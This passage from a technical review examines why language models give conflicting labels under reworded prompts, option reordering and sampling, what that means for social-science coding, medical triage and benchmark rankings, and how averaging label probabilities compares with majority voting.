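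The pattern also holds outside medicine. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reordered the options of multiple-choice questions for 41 models on 12 benchmarks. The gap between the top two options predicted which answers would change, with a median AUROC of 0.85. It also predicted changes among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so it doesn't just identify the questions a model can't answer reliably.

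### How wording shifts the scores

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of the shift. At each layer, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states **h**₀ and **h**₁, the difference in the log probability of an answer *y* is, to a first approximation, at most

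$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

How much the log probability differs between two variants of a prompt depends on how steeply it responds to changes in the hidden state and how far apart the two prompts' hidden states are. In a small Llama model, that distance grew from near zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. Typing errors, stray spaces and punctuation, and synonym swaps all changed the hidden state. Of these three kinds of change, typing errors produced the largest distances and synonym swaps the smallest.

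Liu and Chu conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart, whereas an image classifier pulls pictures of the same class together. The comparison is shaky because they scaled the image classifier's vectors to length one but apparently not the language models', whose hidden states tend to get longer from layer to layer anyway. A high upper bound on the change in probability also doesn't show that a large change occurs.

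*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) offers more direct evidence by tracing some of MedGemma-4B's flips to one internal feature. The feature was highly active for formal questions ("Is cardiomegaly present?") and nearly inactive for casual ones ("Big heart?"). Answers to formal questions were also more cautious. In 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer, the researchers subtracted the feature's contribution to the change. On average, this recovered 45% of the margin between Yes and No, but it reversed only 23 of the flips. Tone alone can therefore shift the scores, but most of these flips also depended on something else.

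### Prompts that leave out the task

Many tests of prompt sensitivity use prompts with no instructions, just the text and a place for the label. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, attribute much of the reported sensitivity to these underspecified prompts. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the labels, on film-review sentiment (SST2), news topics (AG News) and MMLU. They tested three Llama models, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

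The table gives some results for the base versions, with the label chosen by comparing label probabilities. Each cell shows the average accuracy over ten prompts and the standard deviation across those prompts, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SST2 | 69.2 ± 7.3 | 85.4 ± 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 43.6 ± 14.4 | 57.0 ± 0.6 |
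| Llama 3.2 3B, SST2 | 82.6 ± 5.1 | 77.6 ± 11.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, AG News | 60.5 ± 7.6 | 49.4 ± 3.8 |

On MMLU, instructions removed nearly all the variation between prompts. But in the third row they made the model both less accurate and more sensitive, and on AG News they lowered the accuracy of all three base models. Pecher and colleagues call underspecification a primary driver of sensitivity, but their table supports only the weaker claim that it is a large cause in some combinations of model and task.

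Pecher and colleagues also found that, with minimal prompts, Llama 3.1 gave the AG News labels average probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.00025, and nearly all the remaining probability went to words that weren't labels. With instructions, the range was 0.03 to 0.11. The small values under minimal prompts don't imply that the choice between labels is more or less random, although Pecher and colleagues argue that they do. A label at 0.00025 is five times as likely as one at 0.00005, a comfortable margin of 1.6 in log probability. With the same kind of prompt, the same model got roughly 70% of AG News right, compared with 25% for guessing.

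Low label probabilities still help identify less accurate prompts. In every comparison, prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate than the rest. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.34 for Llama 2.

To find where the problem arises in the model, Pecher and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, on the hidden states of each layer. For Llama 3.1, probes on the middle layers did well whether or not the prompt contained instructions. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell in the last layers. This suggests that the model had the information needed for the right label but had trouble turning it into a label word. However, the probes were trained on labelled examples that defined the task, and a minimal prompt gave the model no such information.

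This finding is compatible with Liu and Chu's because two hidden states can be far apart and still lie on the same side of the boundary between positive and negative reviews.

Worked examples can make up for missing instructions. Adding two examples per class to the minimal prompts raised the instruction-trained Llama 3.1's accuracy on SST2 from 84.8% to 95.1% and reduced the standard deviation from 4.0 points to 0.4. It is unclear whether examples also help when the prompt already has instructions. On AG News, the reported accuracies with and without examples are almost identical (49.41% and 49.44% for the base Llama 2), so the examples may never have been added to those prompts.

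### Preferences for positions and label words

Models sometimes favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Suppose one of two options scores *d* higher than the other on content alone, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of *b*. The option with the stronger content then leads by *d* + *b* when it comes first and by *d* − *b* when it comes second. If *d* is larger than *b*, that option wins in either position, but if *d* is smaller, the model picks whichever option comes first, so its answer changes when the options swap places.

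A general preference for certain letters doesn't explain most of the changes in a model's answers when the options are reordered. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for each letter and divided it out of the probabilities. This mainly spread the unstable answers more evenly across the letters, and almost as many answers changed as before. The effect of position must therefore vary from question to question, and a general preference for "A" mainly affects which letter the model picks when its answer is unstable.

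*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed the correct MMLU answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D. The table shows, in percentage points, how much accuracy varied between positions with reasoning modes off.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Prompted to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
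| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Differences in accuracy between prompts give only a minimum estimate of instability, because answers that become correct offset answers that become wrong. Even by this measure, Qwen3 1.7B must have changed its answer on at least 57% of the questions in the worst case. Larger models were mostly steadier, but not in every language. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

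There is less evidence on label words. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compares a model's answers to complementary requests; the two answers should add up to one. For all three models, the discrepancy was larger than the effect of paraphrasing. But most pairs were exactly consistent when the models were given the relevant evidence, including 215 of 288 for Qwen.

A strong enough preference for one label makes a model's answers more consistent. In *PSF-Med*, a larger MedGemma model changed its answer across prompt variants on 9.4% of one set of questions, compared with 18.2% for the 4B version. But the larger model also gave the same answer 85% of the time when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for the smaller one. Some of its consistency probably came from relying less on the X-ray.

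### Random draws

Sampling can change both the explanation and the label, and an invented example with two labels separates the effects. Suppose half of the explanations a model might write lead to a probability of 0.9 for No, and the other half lead to 0.3. Overall, No comes up 60% of the time. If *q* is the probability of No after a given explanation, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

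$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{label draw: } 0.15} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(q)}_{\text{explanation: } 0.09} = 0.24$$

Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.24, or 48%. Most of this disagreement comes from sampling the label, because the label is still quite random at probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, nearly all the disagreement would come from differences between the explanations.

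Greedy decoding hides this variation without removing the uncertainty that causes it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. In a long chain of thought, greedy decoding can also commit the model to early wording that leads to an answer it wouldn't usually reach.

The share of variation that comes from random draws depends on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 34% of the variance in the number of ideas to repeated draws and only 4% to the prompt. For originality, the shares are 11% and 36%. These proportions for creative tasks won't carry over to class labels. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because the estimate can include some of this randomness.

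### Is the scoring to blame?

Some apparent contradictions are scoring errors. If a program expects "B" and the model writes out the text of option B, the program may mark a correct answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such rigid scoring accounts for much of the reported prompt sensitivity. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both with the usual automatic methods and with a language model as judge.

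On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers compared option probabilities. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when they used the judge. The judge made little difference on competition maths, where the usual method already recognized equivalent expressions.

So bad scoring can make a consistent model look erratic. But Hua and colleagues measured the stability of overall accuracy, which can stay the same when some answers flip from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. In a more informative check, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and 73% of the questions got the same grade under all 12 templates. On the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others, though Hua and colleagues present the result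 as strong agreement. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, 48% of the questions had mixed grades.

The two scoring methods also use different outputs, since one compares label probabilities at a single point and the other uses the text the model wrote. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which written answers changed less under reordering when the two disagreed. Changing the method can therefore change which behavior a researcher measures, as well as how accurately. But written answers aren't always more reliable. In Pecher and colleagues' tests on SST2 with minimal prompts, base Llama 3.1 scored 69% by label probabilities and 4% by a search for label words in its text, because it often wrote something else.

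Faghih and colleagues avoided the most obvious scoring problems by grading free-form answers and treating forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal, but they still found many conflicts. Rigid scoring is therefore a poor explanation for most of the flips on individual questions in their data, though it is a good one for huge swings in accuracy between templates.

### People given the same prompts

Subasic and colleagues' comparison with freelancers covered only rewording. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested a wider range of changes by giving the same altered prompts to five open models and to paid annotators. The two tasks were rating how offensive a text was and naming the emotion it described. Ten people answered each combination of text and prompt, while each model answered 100 times.

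Both groups answered less consistently when the set of labels changed, for example when a scale from 1 to 7 replaced five verbal ratings. Some of this inconsistency is unavoidable, because the available answers are different. Typing errors and reversed label order mainly affected the models.

However, reversing the labels also shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels shifted their emotion ratings, both by statistically significant amounts. The first result is weak because it only just passed the usual 5% threshold, and we would expect about one false positive from the 18 comparisons. The second is stronger. An instruction to be careful changed people's emotion labels more than the models'.

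The average distance between answers to the original and altered prompts was higher for people (0.32) than for models (0.22), probably because there were few annotators. Two groups of ten people will differ even with identical instructions. The distance varied much more from one alteration to another for the models (standard deviation 0.14) than for people (0.03), which is consistent with the models being more sensitive to the particular change.

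### Varying and shared errors

The causes differ in whether they push every answer the same way. For an input *x*, a prompt variant *v* and an explanation *e*, the margin of the correct label over its strongest rival can be written as

$$m(x,v,e) = \mu(x) + a(x,v) + b(x,v,e)$$

Here *μ* is the average margin over all the prompts and explanations in use, *a* is the effect of a particular prompt, and *b* is the effect of a particular explanation. Drawing the label at random adds further variation. Averaging over prompts and explanations can shrink *a* and *b*, but it does not change *μ*. If *μ* is negative, the model tends to favor a wrong label, and this error is shared across prompts and explanations.

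Messing makes a similar division for average benchmark scores. Noise from prompt wording and repeated calls shrinks as a researcher averages over more wordings and calls. The effects of the model and the scoring method remain unless the researcher varies those too. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. These shares apply to average scores and are weak evidence about single answers.

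Most causes can produce either kind of error, depending on what the experimenter varies:

| Cause | Varies between answers if | Shared by all answers if |
|---|---|---|
| Small margin | Shifts in wording push it past zero in both directions | The average margin favors a wrong label |
| Missing instructions | Each wording suggests a different reading of the task | Every variant omits the same rule |
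| Preference for a position | The options change places | The order stays fixed |
| Preference for a label word | The verbalizers change | The verbalizers stay fixed |
| Sampling | Some explanations mislead and others don't | Most explanations contain the same mistake |
| Rigid scoring | The method suits some formats only | The method misreads every format |

Every rewording of Errica and colleagues' questions about dates omitted the same rule, which is an example of a shared cause. Ok and colleagues found shared errors when they combined each order of the options with its reverse. The answers to about a third of the unstable questions became stable, but some of those answers were wrong.

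## Why do conflicting labels matter?

The harm from a changed label depends on how someone uses the label. A researcher may count thousands of labels without looking at any individually, while a patient may act on a single answer.

### Findings that depend on the prompt

Social scientists now use language models to label large collections of text, then run statistics on the labels. The *Global Automation Atlas*, for example, is based on 2.3 million labels from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each label rates how far current technology could take over one of 18,797 work tasks in one of 124 countries. The share of tasks labelled "exposed" ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

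To test the prompt, the Atlas team had GPT-5.4 reword it three times while keeping the categories, thresholds and rules the same. They ran each version on 1,000 tasks without naming a country. Between 84% and 89% of the exposed-or-not labels stayed the same, and 96% to 98% of the tasks stayed within one level of their original rating on a four-level scale.

This check measures how stable the labels are, but it doesn't show whether any finding would change. Flips in opposite directions would cancel out. If every flip went the same way, the exposed share in this sample would move by 11 to 16 percentage points. That is too little to close the gap between South Sudan and China, but it would matter for any claim about how much of a country's work is exposed.

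In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how labels from language models affect research findings. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and had 18 models label the texts at temperature zero, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Each hypothesis was tested on the reference labels, which mostly came from human annotators, and on the labels from every combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one based on the reference labels, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

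| Source of labels | False findings | Missed findings | Findings in the wrong direction | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The first column covers hypotheses for which the reference labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover the rest. The overall risk weights the two groups equally.

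Some of these errors are mild. A p-value of 0.06 with the reference labels and 0.04 with the model's counts as a false finding, even though the two results are nearly the same. The rate of false findings approached 70% close to the significance threshold, but errors were also common far from it. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

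Someone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing among models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

It is harder to say how much of this comes from wording alone, because these figures mix changes of model and prompt. In a regression that explained 15% of the variation in errors, prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained part. But "style" here only means whether a prompt included worked examples and how detailed it was. The regression treats two paraphrases in the same style as identical, so it is weak evidence that paraphrasing is harmless.

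*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt better. With the same Mistral model and the same texts, the estimated share of texts opposing abortion was 37.1% with one prompt and 53.9% with another. The correct figure was 67.5%. One prompt emphasized safety and the other asked for step-by-step reasoning, so they weren't paraphrases, but a researcher could reasonably have chosen either. The average of the two estimates would still be far too low.

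### Advice that depends on how a patient writes

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in the UK, most of them helped by a chatbot, worked through invented medical scenarios. Two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. This extreme case doesn't show how often such conflicts occur, or whether wording or random sampling caused this one.

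*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of phrasing more systematically. GPT-4o rewrote 1,954 medical cases in up to four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, making the tone more colorful, or adding hedging and worry. Five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed an in-person visit, and needed a test or referral. Each model answered three times and the researchers took the majority answer, which should have removed much of the random variation between runs.

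Ten doctors made the same decisions for about a third of the cases. Three doctors judged each version, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The majority decision on the original version counted as correct. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, compared with the doctors' average of 90.5%. The colorful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

Some of the rewrites may have changed medically relevant details, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only the cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite.

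| | Average change in accuracy after a rewrite (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Doctors | +0.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The doctors' results in this table are stable partly because the researchers chose the cases for that stability. The models' losses are harder to dismiss. Because these losses are net figures, they also understate how many decisions changed.

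*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with changes in gender and style affecting models' treatment recommendations more than people's. Neither result shows how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026. The five models in the table are all older, and the size of the effect already differs among them by a factor of ten.

*Case as Judge* (2026) warns of the same problem in content moderation, where minor changes to the wording of a platform's policy can alter decisions on posts that haven't changed. A platform can at least use one prompt for everyone, so that identical posts get the same treatment. This doesn't work for triage, because the patient's words are part of the prompt.

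### Scores and rankings

A benchmark score from a single prompt can make a model look more dependable than it is. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% of them correctly in all the wordings that Faghih and colleagues tried. The second figure matters more to someone who needs the right answer however they phrase the question.

Researchers disagree about whether rewording prompts also changes how models rank. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models scored lower on paraphrased questions but that their ranking stayed largely the same. In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, a single small change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

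These results are compatible, because six models form 15 pairs and a swap in any one pair changes the ranking. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. The large changes in rank occurred in the middle of the table, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones with every prompt.

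When a language model grades other models, changing only the grader's prompt can also change their rankings. Subasic and colleagues had one judge model grade four other models using five wordings of the grading instructions. On SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third place. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the ranking never changed. They used only 100 samples per task, repeated three times, so some of the models on SQuAD v2 may have been too close to rank reliably with any prompt.

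One prompt is usually enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two models with similar scores.

### When is some noise tolerable?

Human annotators can also be inconsistent. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out that two trained coders produce different labels from the same codebook, and that one coder would probably label some texts differently a year later.

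In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and labelled them independently, using the same written instructions as 13 models. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other more on texts the researchers disagreed on, and clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement. So some labels conflict because the text has more than one defensible reading, and a model that always gave such a text the same label would only hide the ambiguity.

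Judgments about safety also conflict. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples, and the paper cites earlier work in which people disagreed even more. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.27 for agreement on which of two moderation decisions was better.

However, disagreement between two people differs from one annotator changing a label because of the phrasing. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) makes this distinction and reports that equivalent prompts produced different labels, especially on tasks that call for interpretation. When Subasic and colleagues gave people reworded instructions, the people agreed with each other much more than the models did.

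Errors that cancel out on average still matter for individual decisions. If a model's errors send a healthy patient to hospital and keep a sick one at home, the number of admissions is right but both patients get the wrong care. In the triage study, the errors didn't cancel out even on average, because rewriting the cases often made the models more likely to recommend unnecessary care.

The reply is stronger for statistics about large groups. Suppose a share *π* of the texts truly deserves the label Yes. The model misses a fraction *m* of those texts and wrongly gives Yes to a fraction *f* of the others. The share it labels Yes is then

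$$\hat{\pi} = \pi(1 - m) + (1 - \pi)f$$

The share of texts the model labels Yes equals the true share if the number of misses equals the number of false alarms. Comparing two groups is riskier, as an invented example shows. In every row, the model misses 10% of the true Yes texts.

| True share of Yes, groups A and B | False alarm rate, A and B | Measured share, A and B | True gap | Measured gap |
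|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% | 10% and 10% | 50% and 34% | 20 points | 16 points |
| 40% and 40% | 10% and 10% | 42% and 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% and 40% | 10% and 20% | 42% and 48% | 0 | 6 points |

When the error rates are the same in both groups, labelling errors shrink a real difference but don't create a false one. In the last row, the model makes more mistakes in group B, which creates a false difference. Labelling more texts makes this difference look more certain. It is already statistically significant with 1,000 texts per group (p < 0.01) and would look beyond doubt with 10,000.

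*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that label errors in a regression must be uncorrelated with the independent variables (here, the group), the true outcome and any unobserved confounders. Errors in yes-or-no labels are usually correlated with the true outcome, because a model can only err downward on a true Yes and upward on a true No. This is why the gap shrank in the first row.

Models' labeling errors often seem to be related to the groups being compared. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-4o's labels produced false findings for 26% of the hypotheses with no real difference, compared with 8% for random labels. Borderline p-values probably explain part of this gap. But on some tasks, labels from several models also led to more wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with random errors.

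Highly accurate labels don't guarantee correct conclusions either. On one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 (which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1) still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that a few changed labels can move an estimate if they fall on especially influential observations.

A researcher can check for this by labelling a random sample by hand and comparing the model's error rates across groups. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, argue that valid estimates require such a sample, which researchers can also use to correct the results. They warn that without one, the choice of model or prompt can change an estimate dramatically. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, such corrections reduced false findings to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed findings by up to 60 percentage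 points.

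## How does averaging label probabilities work, and what should it fix?

A hand-labelled sample can correct a statistic, but it doesn't show which of several conflicting labels a particular text should get. To choose one, a researcher has to combine the model's answers. Suppose the model writes *N* explanations for an input *x* under a prompt *P*. After explanation *e<sub>j</sub>*, it gives label *y* the probability *q<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) = *p*(*y* | *P*, *x*, *e<sub>j</sub>*) and then outputs a sampled label *ŷ<sub>j</sub>*. Three rules for picking the final label differ only in what they add up:

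$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Majority vote:} \quad & \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_j = y] \\
\text{Argmax vote:} \quad & \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\arg\max_l q_j(l) = y\big] \\
\text{Soft probability aggregation:} \quad & \arg\max_y \sum_{j=1}^{N} q_j(y)
\end{aligned}$$

If No has a probability of 0.6 and Yes has 0.4 after an explanation, a majority vote adds one vote for No 60% of the time and one for Yes otherwise. An argmax vote always adds one vote for No. Soft probability aggregation, the rule that Yu and colleagues propose, adds 0.6 to the total for No and 0.4 to the total for Yes. Dividing the totals by *N* gives averages and doesn't change which label scores highest.

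### Removing the random draw

For a given explanation, the model samples label *y* with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*(*y*), so the sampled label adds *q<sub>j</sub>*(*y*) to the count for *y* on average. Soft aggregation adds that amount every time. The average label probability is therefore the share of votes that *y* would get if the model kept the same explanations and sampled the labels repeatedly. The vote share in a single majority vote is a noisy estimate of this average.

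If every explanation gives No 0.6 and Yes 0.4, a majority vote over nine draws picks No about 73% of the time, while averaging the probabilities always picks No. Adding draws raises the vote's rate slowly, to about 85% with 25 draws. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, calculate that reaching 90% takes 40 draws. Averaging helps most when the labels' probabilities are close. If every explanation gave No 0.9, a vote over nine draws would pick No 99.9% of the time.

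Explanations usually differ, so a general formula has to allow for that. Let *q* be the probability of one particular label after a randomly sampled explanation. If the model samples its explanations independently, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{vote share}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(q)}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{average probability}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{N}$$

The term E[*q*(1 − *q*)] is the variance from drawing labels, and averaging the probabilities removes it. In the earlier example, where half the explanations led to a probability of 0.9 and half to 0.3, this term was 0.15 and Var(*q*) was 0.09. With nine explanations, the variance is 0.027 for the vote share and 0.010 for the average probability. A vote would need 24 explanations to be as precise as an average over nine.

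Statisticians call this step Rao–Blackwellization. It replaces a random quantity with its expected value given what is already known, which leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged and never increases its variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same step for benchmark scores. On tests without chain of thought, a model is scored by the probability it assigns to the right answer instead of by a sampled answer. If that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, this removes two-thirds of the variance in the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the law of total variance, which explains this reduction, to separate the noise of generating answers from the noise of choosing questions.

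The guarantee covers the estimated share, however, not which label wins. Suppose nine explanations in ten give the correct label a probability of 0.45 and the tenth gives it 1, so that its overall share is 0.505. With three explanations, averaging picks the correct label only if at least one is the rare kind, which happens 27% of the time, while a majority vote picks it 51% of the time. With nine explanations, averaging picks it 61% of the time and a majority vote 51%. Less noise will usually make the choice more reliable, but this contrived case shows that it may not when there are very few explanations.

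### With many samples, the vote catches up

As the number of explanations grows, the vote share and the average probability approach the same value. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, write it as a sum over every explanation the model might produce:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid e, x)\, p(e \mid x)$$

Each explanation counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it. There are too many possible explanations to list, so both rules estimate the sum from a sample. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Escape Sky-High Cost*, use the law of large numbers to show that as the sample grows, the winner of a majority vote tends toward the label with the largest *p*(*y* | *x*). Averaging therefore adds little when there are hundreds of samples per input.

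On easy questions, a few samples are enough. The same paper proposes drawing answers in small batches and stopping once all the answers in a batch agree. On grade-school maths with GPT-4, this took about 8 samples per problem instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. When the answers are that uniform, removing sampling noise improves almost nothing.

The vote and the average approach the same value only if the label probabilities are computed at the sampling temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1, five explanations give label A a probability of 0.85 and four give label B a probability of 0.95. The probabilities over all nine explanations then add up to 4.45 for A and 4.55 for B. At temperature 0.7, the 0.85 becomes about 0.92 and the 0.95 about 0.985, so the totals are 4.67 for A and 4.33 for B. If a program samples labels at temperature 0.7 but averages probabilities computed at temperature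 1, the average will favor B, while a vote over many draws from these explanations will settle on A.

Temperature also affects which explanations the model writes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* that a higher temperature made single answers to maths problems less accurate but made the vote more accurate once there were enough samples. The best temperature was often near 1. With few samples, lower temperatures did better, because a vote over widely scattered answers needs more samples to settle. Averaging label probabilities should ease this trade-off for classification, because a researcher can sample varied explanations at a high temperature without the noise of drawing each label.

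Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* warns that it may only move the variance from the sampling of answers into the probabilities themselves, or introduce bias. At temperature zero, a probability of 0.51 becomes 1, so a small difference between two explanations can reverse the predicted label.

### What remains after averaging

Averaging completely removes the noise from sampling a label, even with one explanation. The error from differences between explanations shrinks only as the number of explanations grows, at the same rate as in a vote. Averaging does not correct an overall preference for the wrong label. If the model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 after every explanation, averaging always picks the wrong label, while a majority vote of nine sampled labels is right 27% of the time by chance. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging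 Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) similarly separates estimation error, which falls with more samples or better estimates of confidence, from model error, which stays the same.

Reasoning can make a model's remaining wrong answers more likely to be identical. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode off and on, sampling eight answers per question. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question were identical. With reasoning on, the rate rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths. The models were still wrong less often with reasoning on. But when the remaining errors agree, neither a vote nor an average can cancel them out.

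A long explanation can also leave averaging with nothing to remove. If the explanation states its conclusion, the matching label will have a probability close to 1, and adding probabilities is then the same as counting votes. Althoubi cites a study of hard science questions in which even the answers that disagreed with the majority had a median margin of 20.52 in log probability, or odds of roughly 800 million to one. Averaging should therefore help most with short explanations that leave the label open, like those in the firefighter example.

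### How averaging differs from the argmax vote

The argmax vote also removes the noise of the draw, but it discards the size of each probability. Suppose five explanations give A a probability of 0.55 and four give B a probability of 0.95. The argmax vote picks A by five to four. The probabilities add up to

$$A: 5(0.55) + 4(0.05) = 2.95, \qquad B: 5(0.45) + 4(0.95) = 6.05$$

so averaging picks B by a wide margin. An ordinary majority vote over sampled labels would also pick B about 91% of the time, because its expected vote shares are the averages. Replacing each sampled label with the most probable one makes every individual label more faithful to its explanation, but here it reverses the outcome.

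More samples don't remove this disagreement, because the argmax vote estimates the share of explanations that make a label the most probable, even if only slightly, while averaging estimates the label's overall probability.

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on whether the model's confidence tracks correctness. If labels at 0.95 are usually right and labels at 0.55 are right little more than half the time, B is the better choice. If the four confident explanations all repeat the same mistake, A may be correct, and the argmax vote will select it while averaging will not. Averaging is therefore more vulnerable to overconfidence than voting is.

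### Confidence within a single question

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing between conflicting answers to the same question. Calibration means that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. If it reports a confidence of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated. But because it gives every answer to a question the same confidence, that confidence can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

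They therefore measured how often the right answer had the higher confidence when a model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same question. Guessing would score 50%. They also used each measure of confidence to weight the votes, and counted how many samples an unweighted vote needed to match a weighted vote of ten samples. The table gives averages over nine models and four benchmarks.

| Source of the confidence score | Calibration error | Right answer has higher confidence | Plain-vote samples needed to match ten |
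|---|---|---|---|
| Model states whether it is confident, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Model states a number from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Probability of the whole response, adjusted for length | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| Probability of "1" when the model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

The method with the smallest calibration error helped least. The best method ranked the right answer higher only 62% of the time and raised accuracy by 1.1% relative to a plain vote of ten.

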